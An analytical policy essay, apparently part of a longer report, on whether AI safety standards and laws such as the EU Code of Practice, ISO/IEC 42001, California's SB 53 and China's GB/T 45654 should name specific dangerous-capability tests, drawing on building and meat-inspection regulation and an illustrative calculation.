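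Developers must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder to run many tests and report only the most flattering result. The samples also let officials see whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the test computer was broken.

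The Code is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about bad results. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then assess it again. But the developer defines "unacceptable". It must justify its risk levels and include at least one that the model has not reached, though it could meet the second requirement by adding a very high level.

There are two exemptions from outside testing. The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. If both models scored 99% on an easy benchmark,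 you couldn't tell from the scores whether the new one was more dangerous, but the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out a test that easy.

The other exemption is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer could hold a public call for 20 business days, get no suitable replies and proceed without an evaluator, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

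Since then, the Commission has added more detail about who should test than about what they should run. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Its next workshop, in January 2027, is about evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods with the kind of access an employee has. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks how long these evaluators should stay, what they should see, and when a developer may delay or censor their findings. A Commission study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), has a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company.

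A good evaluator will often choose a good test, so this work is useful. But two well-qualified evaluators could still choose different tests for the same model.

### Company safety frameworks

Several developers had written frontier safety frameworks before the Code existed. Each is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities to look for, what level of capability is concerning, and what the company will do if a model reaches that level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

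*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted part of the Code.

The frameworks are more concrete than the standards. They name risks in advance, while the standards describe how an organisation should find its own. They also specify what triggers closer examination. Microsoft, for example, first checks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests if it finds them. General risk management standards rarely include such triggers. Meta linked its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, withhold release, or release.

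Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic came closest, by loosely modelling its safety levels on the American government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Most of the frameworks' thresholds describe a catastrophe the company wants to avoid, with no estimate of how likely it is.

Aviation has a much clearer limit. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Since a year has 8,760 hours, that is

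1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,155

years of continuous flying per failure. An engineer can disagree with this number, but at least there is a number to disagree with. An AI developer that wanted a comparable limit would have to estimate how often a given test score leads to an attack, and nobody has the records to do that well.

Some frameworks also measure "marginal" risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. This is reasonable for a single model, but the total risk can grow without any company exceeding its own limit. Suppose 20% of beginners could complete some dangerous task with a search engine, and each company allows its new model to add 10 percentage points. After the first release, 30% can do it. If each later company includes the earlier models in its baseline, the figure can reach 40% after the second release and 70% after the fifth, and every company can truthfully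 report that its model added only 10 points. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to define the baseline, which would at least make this growth visible.

The standards have the opposite faults to the frameworks. They tell an organisation to justify its criteria, combine several methods of analysis, admit what it doesn't know and connect its results to the likelihood and severity of harm, but they are abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, change slowly and rarely mention outside testing. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches. That would fill in the frameworks' reasoning but would not by itself produce a common test or threshold.

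The comparison used published documents, so a company may have good reasons for its thresholds that it hasn't published. Unpublished reasons don't help an outsider who wants to check the thresholds.

Most frameworks are at degree 2 or 3, but a company can go further. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 names MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure, and says the company will keep its models' rate of dishonesty below one in two. A named dataset with a pass mark is close to degree 6, but this pass mark allows a model to lie in 49% of the test cases. xAI did not need a committee to agree to that figure, and a committee probably would not have accepted it.

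### One risk, three sets of tests

Developers publish their results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. Three reports from 2025 show how differently companies tested for help with biological weapons:

| Model | Main tests | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | A trial in which people with and without the model planned how to acquire a biological weapon; virology tasks; expert red-teaming | It could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it added safeguards |
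| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Long written questions; problems about laboratory work that had gone wrong | It had no definitive proof that the model had reached its "High" level but treated it as if it had |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-choice questions, including WMDP; open-ended questions for experts to review | The model had not reached its threshold |

In Anthropic's trial, people with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Readers can't compare this result with Gemini's score on a set of multiple-choice questions. Gemini may have been less dangerous, or a trial with people might have revealed more. The companies also defined their thresholds differently, so the same result might have worried one company but not another.

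The three models are from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But the three companies tested for the same danger within a few months of each other, with plenty of money and expert advice, and still chose different tests.

Differences in testing effort make the results harder to compare. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the practices of eight developers from the United States and China with the Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, "pass@5" results, which count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts.

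Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt scores about 83%. A company that reports single attempts could therefore look far more cautious than one that reports pass@5, even if their models are identical. Both reports would be true, and a careful reader could work out the difference if each company had described its method.

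### State laws in the US

American states have mostly written laws about these frameworks, not about tests. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which would make large developers publish their own safety protocols, including how they assess risk. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as the centre of an "emerging consensus" on regulating frontier AI.

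SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators set these numbers to define the harm, but the developer chooses the evaluations and thresholds, so the law is at degree 2.

In both states, the definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. If a model helped 60 people in different towns each kill one person with poison, those deaths might therefore fall outside the definition. A draft federal law published in June 2026 left out this condition.

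SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. The legislature left the details of testing to those standards, but a developer that consults ISO/IEC 42001 will find an instruction to choose its own tests.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has considered going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

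The table compares them with the state laws. The last column is partly a prediction, because much depends on how the regulator uses its powers.

| Law or proposal | Main duty or power | Who would choose the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Developers publish a safety framework | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The developer for its own testing, the regulator for federal evaluations |
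| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | In practice, the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Probably the government's evaluators |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it. The July version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could probably still name a test.

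Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, supported the July bill because he thinks that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might lead verifiers to develop better tests, but it might also lead developers to hire the verifier with the easiest ones. Accountability for outcomes works well against this where harm is common, as with fraud by chatbots, because a lax verifier would soon have a bad record. With biological weapons, a lax verifier could have a perfect record for ten years before a catastrophe occurred.

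The MONITOR Act, sponsored by Senator Adam Schiff, is the most likely of the three to produce a common test, because a regulator that can refuse approval can require a test that the law doesn't name. If the regulator told developers it expected a beginners' trial, they would run one. It could change the tasks the following year without asking Congress or winning a vote among 49 countries. But unless it published its expectations, it could also ask more of one developer than of another.

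The SAFE AI Act would bring government evaluators into the companies, where they could examine models the public never sees. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as Cybench stayed useful. A test named in the bill could therefore be obsolete before it was required.

### Who can rewrite the rules

Speed is the best argument for leaving dangerous-capability testing outside formal standards. A company can quickly add a new danger to its framework, but it can also drop an old one. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with the subject through its other policies. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI signed, so in Europe it must now assess a risk it had taken off its own list, even though the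 Code names no test for it.

Both the Code and SB 53 make it harder for developers to rewrite their frameworks quietly. The Code requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, log changes and the reasons for them, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a significant change and a justification. Neither requires anyone else's consent in advance, so a developer whose new model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold first and justify the change afterwards. The AI Office could object that the new threshold wasn't "appropriate", but that term is vague enough to dispute.

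A standards committee would make such a change difficult, because national bodies could block it if enough of them objected. They could block an improvement just as easily, and they tend to know less about testing the newest models than the people who write company frameworks. The Code's drafting process was a compromise in which independent experts wrote the text and hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners sent comments but had no formal vote.

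Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53 mostly fails this test, because California can check that a developer followed its own framework but has little basis for calling the framework too weak. The Code does better, because the AI Office can check whether a developer assessed all four risks, used outside evaluators and reported every relevant result. The Commission has also begun questioning developers, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

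The Code could also become stricter over time because it repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. If most leading developers ran trials with beginners, a company that used only multiple-choice questions would struggle to claim that its methods were state of the art, and the AI Office could insist on a trial without amending the Code. But this depends on what the leading developers do. If they all stopped running these expensive trials at the same time, each could cite the others as evidence that the trials were no longer state of the art.

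## What is lost when a standard names no test

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a chatbot built on the same downloadable model. Neither retrains the model, so the two chatbots start out equally dangerous. Both companies want to conform to a standard with this clause: "The organisation shall define and document test procedures."

Alder's engineers write 100 multiple-choice questions about biology and decide that any score below 50% is acceptable. The model gets 41 right. The test takes an afternoon, and the written procedure fills two pages.

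Birch runs a ten-day beginners' trial with 200 people, half using the model and half a search engine. In the model group, 35% finish the work, compared with 20% in the search engine group. The margin of error on this 15-point difference is about 12 percentage points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Birch concludes that the model gives beginners real help, delays its release and adds safeguards.

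Both companies conform to the clause. Alder also has a cheaper test, an earlier release and a more reassuring report.

### Comparing, auditing and enforcing

A customer who reads both reports can't compare them, because no formula converts 41 correct answers into percentage points of help for beginners. The customer may well choose Alder, which found an "acceptable" result, over Birch, which found a danger. The results in real developers' 2025 reports on Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were just as hard to compare.

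An auditor can check that Alder wrote its procedure before running the test, that the scores match the records and that somebody responsible signed the report. The auditor may think that 100 questions are far too few, but the clause sets no minimum.

American meat inspectors have worked under a similar arrangement. In 1997 the government introduced a system in which meat plants identify their own hazards, choose which points to control, and monitor them. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes how it handled two kinds of bacteria. For Salmonella, inspectors took samples, government laboratories tested them, and plants had to meet an enforceable limit. For E. coli, plants ran their own tests, and inspectors checked "for the testing rather than for the testing results per se". Scientists had enough data to justify limits for Salmonella, but not for E.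 coli.

As with the E. coli tests, nobody has the data to justify a pass mark for dangerous-capability evaluations. The meat system had serious failures. Many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge a plant's plan. One ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001, but inspectors took no action, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak. The case shows that a plant can operate under plans and inspections and still sell contaminated beef. It doesn't prove that the new system was worse than the old one, in which inspectors prodded and sniffed carcasses and couldn't detect bacteria.

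To fine Alder, a regulator would have to prove that Alder's test was inadequate. Alder would hire an expert to explain that many researchers use multiple-choice questions, and the regulator would hire another to explain why they aren't enough. If the clause had required a trial with at least 50 people in each group, the regulator could have counted the people. May cites earlier work suggesting that performance-based rules may cost more to enforce when they are vague and the enforcers lack expertise. Process requirements can have the same problem, because "adequate procedures" is no easier to prove or disprove than "adequate safety".

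Small companies have to pay to find out what testing will be enough. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the European programme at about 35 standards, typically priced at €100 to €300 each. Buying them all would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, though the EU court ruling on free access should reduce the bill for standards that the Commission has cited. The clause on testing may then require a small company to choose a suitable test itself, in which case it also needs a consultant.

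Kilian and colleagues prefer standards that set thresholds for some high-risk requirements, because companies could then choose the most efficient or inventive way to meet them. They add that committees would need more technical experts to write such standards. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and could gain from standards of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A clear target at least lets a small company work out what compliance will cost.

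### What a certificate tells a buyer

Alder and Birch could both obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Private certification bodies audit companies and award the certificates, which typically last three years with a yearly check, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). ISO doesn't inspect companies, as the think tank CEPA explains.

The certificate attests that the company has a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. For this reason, *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to the audit result.

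Two months after the audit, Alder could replace its model with a far more capable one and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedure for changing models. That procedure might be to run the same 100 questions again.

BSI, which sells certification, calls a certificate "a visible signal of proactive governance". That may be true, but a buyer can easily mistake it for a signal about the product. In New Zealand in the 1990s, home buyers generally believed that official approval certified their house as weathertight (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012, *Weathertight buildings*), but many of the houses leaked.

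### Do management-system standards change anything?

A certificate for a process would still be useful if companies with certified processes got better results. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so researchers have had little time to compare certified AI companies with others. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, says the standard has strengths in governance and cites early empirical work on it, but notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no way to score a system's exposure to them. Older standards on safety, quality and the environment have a much longer record.

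The most encouraging study concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard and the basis for the newer ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for American workplaces. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate. To separate this from the effect of the standard, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%.

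This is good evidence that process requirements can prevent harm. It also suggests that a buyer can learn something from a certificate even if the process achieves nothing, because careful companies are more likely to be certified.

ISO 9001, a quality management standard, did less for safety, which isn't its purpose. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

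Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, have produced mixed results. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 studies that used measured pollution or energy use instead of managers' opinions. Eight found that certified companies did better or improved, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed findings. Two of the largest used the same American register of toxic emissions. One covered 3,709 factories, 151 of them certified, and found bigger reductions at the certified ones. The other covered 7,899 and found no significant relationship.

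The same article also reports a new study of 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Its estimates imply that a company with certificates at all its sites used about 16% less energy per unit of output in a given year than one with none, after allowing for past energy use and other differences. Certified companies also used a larger share of renewable energy. But their carbon emissions per unit of non-renewable energy were not detectably lower, so they used less fuel without switching to noticeably cleaner fuel.

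A larger pool of research is more favourable. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies covering 182,926 companies and found that ISO 14001 and EMAS, the EU's own environmental scheme, had a positive effect overall. The effect was stronger for companies with more mature certification. Researchers often distinguish companies that really change how they work from those that do just enough to get the certificate. Birch would probably belong to the first group and Alder to the second, but their certificates would look the same.

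Some of these benefits should carry over to AI. A company that has to make someone responsible for handling misuse is more likely to notice it than one where nobody has the job. But a factory with a poor safety system soon finds out, because people get hurt, and it can count the injuries and try something else. A developer whose tests fail to detect that a model can help with biological weapons may see nothing wrong for years. Saving energy also saves money, whereas a thorough evaluation costs money and may delay a release. The older standards also often worked alongside specific laws. All 3,709 factories in the American study had to obey air pollution regulations, with or without a certificate.

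### New Zealand's leaky houses

New Zealand's building reforms show what can happen when a rule sets a goal but inspectors have no agreed way to check it. In 1991 Parliament replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based system. From January 1993, builders could use new designs and materials if an inspector accepted that the result would meet the building code.

In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand, which is wetter than the Mediterranean. The houses had no eaves, and their continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement had no gap behind it for water to drain away. Their frames were often untreated timber. Rain got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the accounting firm PwC estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had such problems. For a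 middle figure of 42,000, it put the cost of repairs at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

The leaky houses broke the building code, as MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, a government case study, acknowledges, but nobody stopped developers from building them. May found that local authorities and private certifiers couldn't judge how the new wall systems would perform and had little guidance on how to do so. Developers could build in a town with lenient officials or choose a lenient private certifier, which led to a "race to the bottom".

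Alder could shop around for an auditor in the same way. It is even less constrained than the New Zealand builders were, because their code set a goal for the finished house, while Alder's clause covers only its paperwork.

Zuccollo and Hensen mention other problems too, including thin evidence about moisture, forgotten lessons from earlier wall failures and a slow response to early warnings. The fashion for Mediterranean houses and the switch to untreated timber were separate decisions, and people didn't foresee how badly they would combine. Detailed rules might not have prevented the leaks, since Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar problems under more prescriptive rules. But May thinks New Zealand's old rules would probably have led people to identify the problem before it became a crisis.

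Layton argues that the repair bill greatly exaggerates the net cost of the new system:

| Adjustment | Remaining cost |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | NZ$11.3 billion |
| Convert to 1991 prices | NZ$5.6 billion |
| Count later spending as worth less, at 8% a year | NZ$1.9 billion |
| Remove leaks that would have happened under the old rules | NZ$1.46 billion |
| Remove taxes, which the government gets back | NZ$1.30 billion |
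| Add buildings other than homes | NZ$1.43 billion |

If the freedom to innovate made building about 1.8% more productive, the gain would have covered the cost of the damage. The table leaves out illness and stress, and the 8% discount rate has a large effect, since it values NZ$100 of repairs in 2020 at about NZ$10 in 1991. Layton concludes only that a fair judgement has to include the benefits, not that the leaks were unimportant.

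A small gain in productivity can compensate for rotten timber, which builders can replace, but not in the same way for a biological attack. The lesson about delay carries over better from building to AI, because if every developer uses a different test, regulators may take longer to notice that a whole class of models has the same dangerous ability.

In 2004, New Zealand replaced its performance-based rules with a system that was "still performance-based but more conservative", according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

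### When the named test is a bad one

A committee can also do harm by naming the wrong test. The law professor Cary Coglianese gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). American regulators once required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults struggled to open the containers too. Some then left them open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Regulators took years to require that adults also be able to open the containers.

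A standard that measured only how often a model refuses dangerous requests could go wrong in the same way. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score, but nurses and students would then switch to a model with fewer safeguards, which people with worse intentions could also use.

Car air bags are the other example. Regulators first tested them with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk. A trial with beginners might similarly miss a model that helps beginners little but greatly helps someone with a biology degree.

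In both examples, the companies met the requirement as written, without cheating as Volkswagen did, but the requirement was too narrow. But in each case regulators had one common test to correct. If every car maker had chosen its own dummies, the problem would probably have taken longer to find and fix.

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based rules work especially badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese doesn't reject these rules, and notes that there is little empirical evidence about their strengths and weaknesses. For dangerous capabilities, the warning applies most strongly to pass marks. A standard that required a test and a published result would depend less on knowing exactly where danger begins.

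A named test can also lead a company to drop a better one. If the standard named a set of 500 questions, Birch's finance director would ask why the company was still paying 200 beginners to spend ten days in a laboratory when the standard didn't require it. If Birch then cancelled the study, the clause would have made Birch's testing worse, even though it improved Alder's.

### A calculation with assumed figures

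Whether naming a test does more good than harm depends on how quickly the test becomes outdated and what developers would do without it. A simple calculation can show how these factors interact, though all its figures are assumptions for illustration, not estimates of how real tests perform.

Suppose a named test has a 0.8 chance of catching a dangerous capability when it is new, and that this chance halves every year as the questions leak and developers train towards them. If the committee replaces the test every *T* years with an equally good one, the average chance is

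0.8 × (1 − 0.5ᵀ) ÷ (0.693 × *T*)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For a test fixed for five years, this comes to about 0.22. For one renewed every year, it is about 0.58.

Now suppose that the standard names no test. Like Alder, 60% of developers use a weak test, which catches the capability with probability 0.3. The other 40%, like Birch, use a strong one, which catches it with probability 0.9. Both groups keep their tests up to date, so these chances don't fall. The average is

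0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

On these figures, a test renewed every year is slightly better than free choice, and a test fixed for five years is much worse, even worse than having every developer use Alder's test (0.3).

By the end of the fifth year, the fixed test would also perform well below its average, catching only one dangerous model in 40. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that the test never flags a harmless one. When the test is new, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Five years later the chance is 9.8%, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the certificate looks the same.

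Other assumptions would change the ranking:

- *Speed of renewal.* The named test beats free choice only if the committee renews it at least every 14 months or so. With renewal every two years, about the pace of SC 42's faster revisions, the average is 0.43.
- *Speed of ageing.* A test fixed for five years beats free choice if it takes more than about 4.1 years to lose half its power. A trial with people might last that long, but a public set of questions probably wouldn't.
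- *Developers' care.* If more than about 46% of developers used the strong test, free choice would beat even yearly renewal.
- *Upkeep of private tests.* If developers also left their own tests unchanged for five years, and those tests aged just as fast, free choice would average only 0.15. The fixed named test would then win, with 0.22.
- *Who builds the dangerous models.* The calculation treats all developers alike. If careful developers built 80% of the dangerous models, free choice would catch 78% of them. If they built only 10%, it would catch 36%, and yearly renewal would be far better.

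The last assumption may matter most, and it is hard to check. The companies with the most capable models tend to have the largest testing teams, which is a reason to let developers choose their own tests. But a standard is most useful for developers that would otherwise do very little testing, and a single careless developer with a capable model could cause a catastrophe.

### The named test as a minimum

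A standard doesn't have to choose between a single compulsory test and complete freedom. It could require every developer to run the named test and also let them run others. Assume that the weaker of two tests never catches anything that the stronger one misses, so a developer with two tests is only as good as the better of them at any given time. The averages are then:

| Rule | What developers do | Average chance of catching the capability |
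|---|---|---|
| No named test | Use their own tests | 0.54 |
| Minimum fixed for five years | Add it to their own tests | 0.58 |
| Minimum fixed for five years | The 60% drop their weak test; the rest keep their strong one | 0.49 |
| Minimum fixed for five years | Everyone runs only the named test | 0.22 |
| Minimum renewed yearly | Careful developers keep their strong test | 0.71 |
| Minimum renewed yearly | Everyone runs only the named test | 0.58 |

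A minimum can make detection worse only if developers stop running their own tests, which is a risk. In a summary of earlier research on performance-based rules, May reports that companies have only a limited incentive to do more than the minimum.

A required minimum test that is renewed every year works better than letting developers choose their own tests, even if no developer runs any others. But if the test stays fixed for five years, the requirement does more harm than good as soon as the weaker developers substitute it for their own tests. The calculation ignores the cost of the tests and how often they flag harmless models, both of which would count against a demanding minimum.

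## Standards that name tests and ways to keep them current

A named minimum test is useful only if somebody keeps updating it. A few AI standards already set pass marks or testing schedules, and car makers and encryption companies have worked with named tests for decades.

### China's 90% pass mark

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The 90% applies to the model's own output, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter afterwards.

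Appendix B describes how to test:

| Material | Minimum size | Expected result | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable answers, both in a manual check and in an automated one | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | The model refuses no more than 5% | Monthly |
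| Keywords for finding risky text | 10,000 | None | Weekly |

This falls short of degree 6 because each developer writes its own questions. Appendix B is also marked "for Reference", so only the 90% pass mark is a firm requirement, while the question bank sizes, updates and limits on refusals are guidance. A 2024 predecessor that CSET translated had the question banks in its main text, so the drafters kept the pass mark but loosened the rules for the test it applies to.

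An overall pass mark can also hide a serious weakness. Under Appendix B, a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. A model that answered all 50 badly and the rest well would score 97.5%.

The two refusal banks are the best idea in the appendix, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. According to press reporting quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the internet regulator introduced limits on how many questions a model may decline. A test for help with biological weapons could use the same pairing, with dangerous requests in one bank and nurses' and students' questions in the other.

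But the Chinese standard has no such test. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 predecessor told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters then removed the reference. The 31 risks in the final version don't include these weapons.

### The exam behind the exam

The standard is officially voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for a government filing that public chatbots need. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process, based on interviews from 2024. A company submits its question set and gives officials test accounts. The officials, or agencies working for them, run their own unpublished tests. If the model does badly, the company adjusts it and tries again.

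The published figures therefore help companies prepare for the test, but meeting them may not be enough to pass. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, because provincial offices often wanted more than the standard required. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* reports that agencies now make money by coaching companies for the test.

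All this hasn't stopped companies from launching chatbots. China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 663 models by December 2025.

A high compliance score is weak evidence that the standard has changed a model. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Most of the questions came from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Chinese models complied more than foreign ones in all six categories, especially on ideology and the constitution, but five of the 11 foreign models also met the threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above the best Chinese model in a ten-model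 comparison, although Anthropic had no Chinese licence at stake.

When Cui and colleagues gave the models a dangerous persona and told them not to refuse, average compliance fell from 97% to 91% for the Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the others. This suggests that Chinese developers trained for more than the simple questions in Appendix B, possibly because they expected the officials to run their own tests. The grading is debatable, however, because the three legal experts who judged 249 of the questions had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

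Political answers also vary a good deal between Chinese models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of sensitive questions. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. This doesn't prove that GLM would fail the official exam, because the model that foreigners test may differ from the service that people use in China.

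China may be moving towards shared test questions. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that authorities have started building a state-led safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

### A grade that moves with the competition

The MLCommons consortium released version 1.0 of its AILuminate test in December 2024. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including weapons capable of mass casualties, and uses about 12,000 hidden prompts. MLCommons uses AI models to identify answers that break the rules, then compares the share of those answers with the share from a reference system built from smaller, openly available models.

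A model gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference gives 2% bad answers, "Good" covers 1% to 3% and "Poor" means more than 6%. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, which is 0.1%.

A relative scale can stay useful for a long time, because MLCommons can choose a better reference as models improve. But "Good" then means only that a model is about as safe as its competitors, all of which might be dangerous. AILuminate also measures how a chatbot responds to a request, so a very capable model that reliably refuses can get the top grade. Readers can learn little from that grade about what a criminal could do with the same model after bypassing its safeguards.

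MLCommons is a non-profit, but its members include companies that sell AI models and chips. These companies can help shape the test and then advertise a good grade on it.

### A standard with its own insurance business

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). AIUC revises the standard every quarter, far faster than any ISO committee could. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco among the standard's contributors.

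The standard also requires qualified third parties to test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools, according to the January 2026 wording in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. These clauses don't name a test or a pass mark, so they are at degree 3. AIUC supplies the detail itself, with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC approved.

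The controls on cyber attacks and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats are looser. They require guardrails and documentation, but the quarterly tests in the same list don't explicitly cover these threats. A company could have its customer service agent tested for angry replies every quarter without ever checking whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises a more basic concern. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. It also approves the auditors, whom customers then choose. Zeltser compares this with how credit rating agencies, before the 2008 financial crisis, collected fees from the companies they rated.

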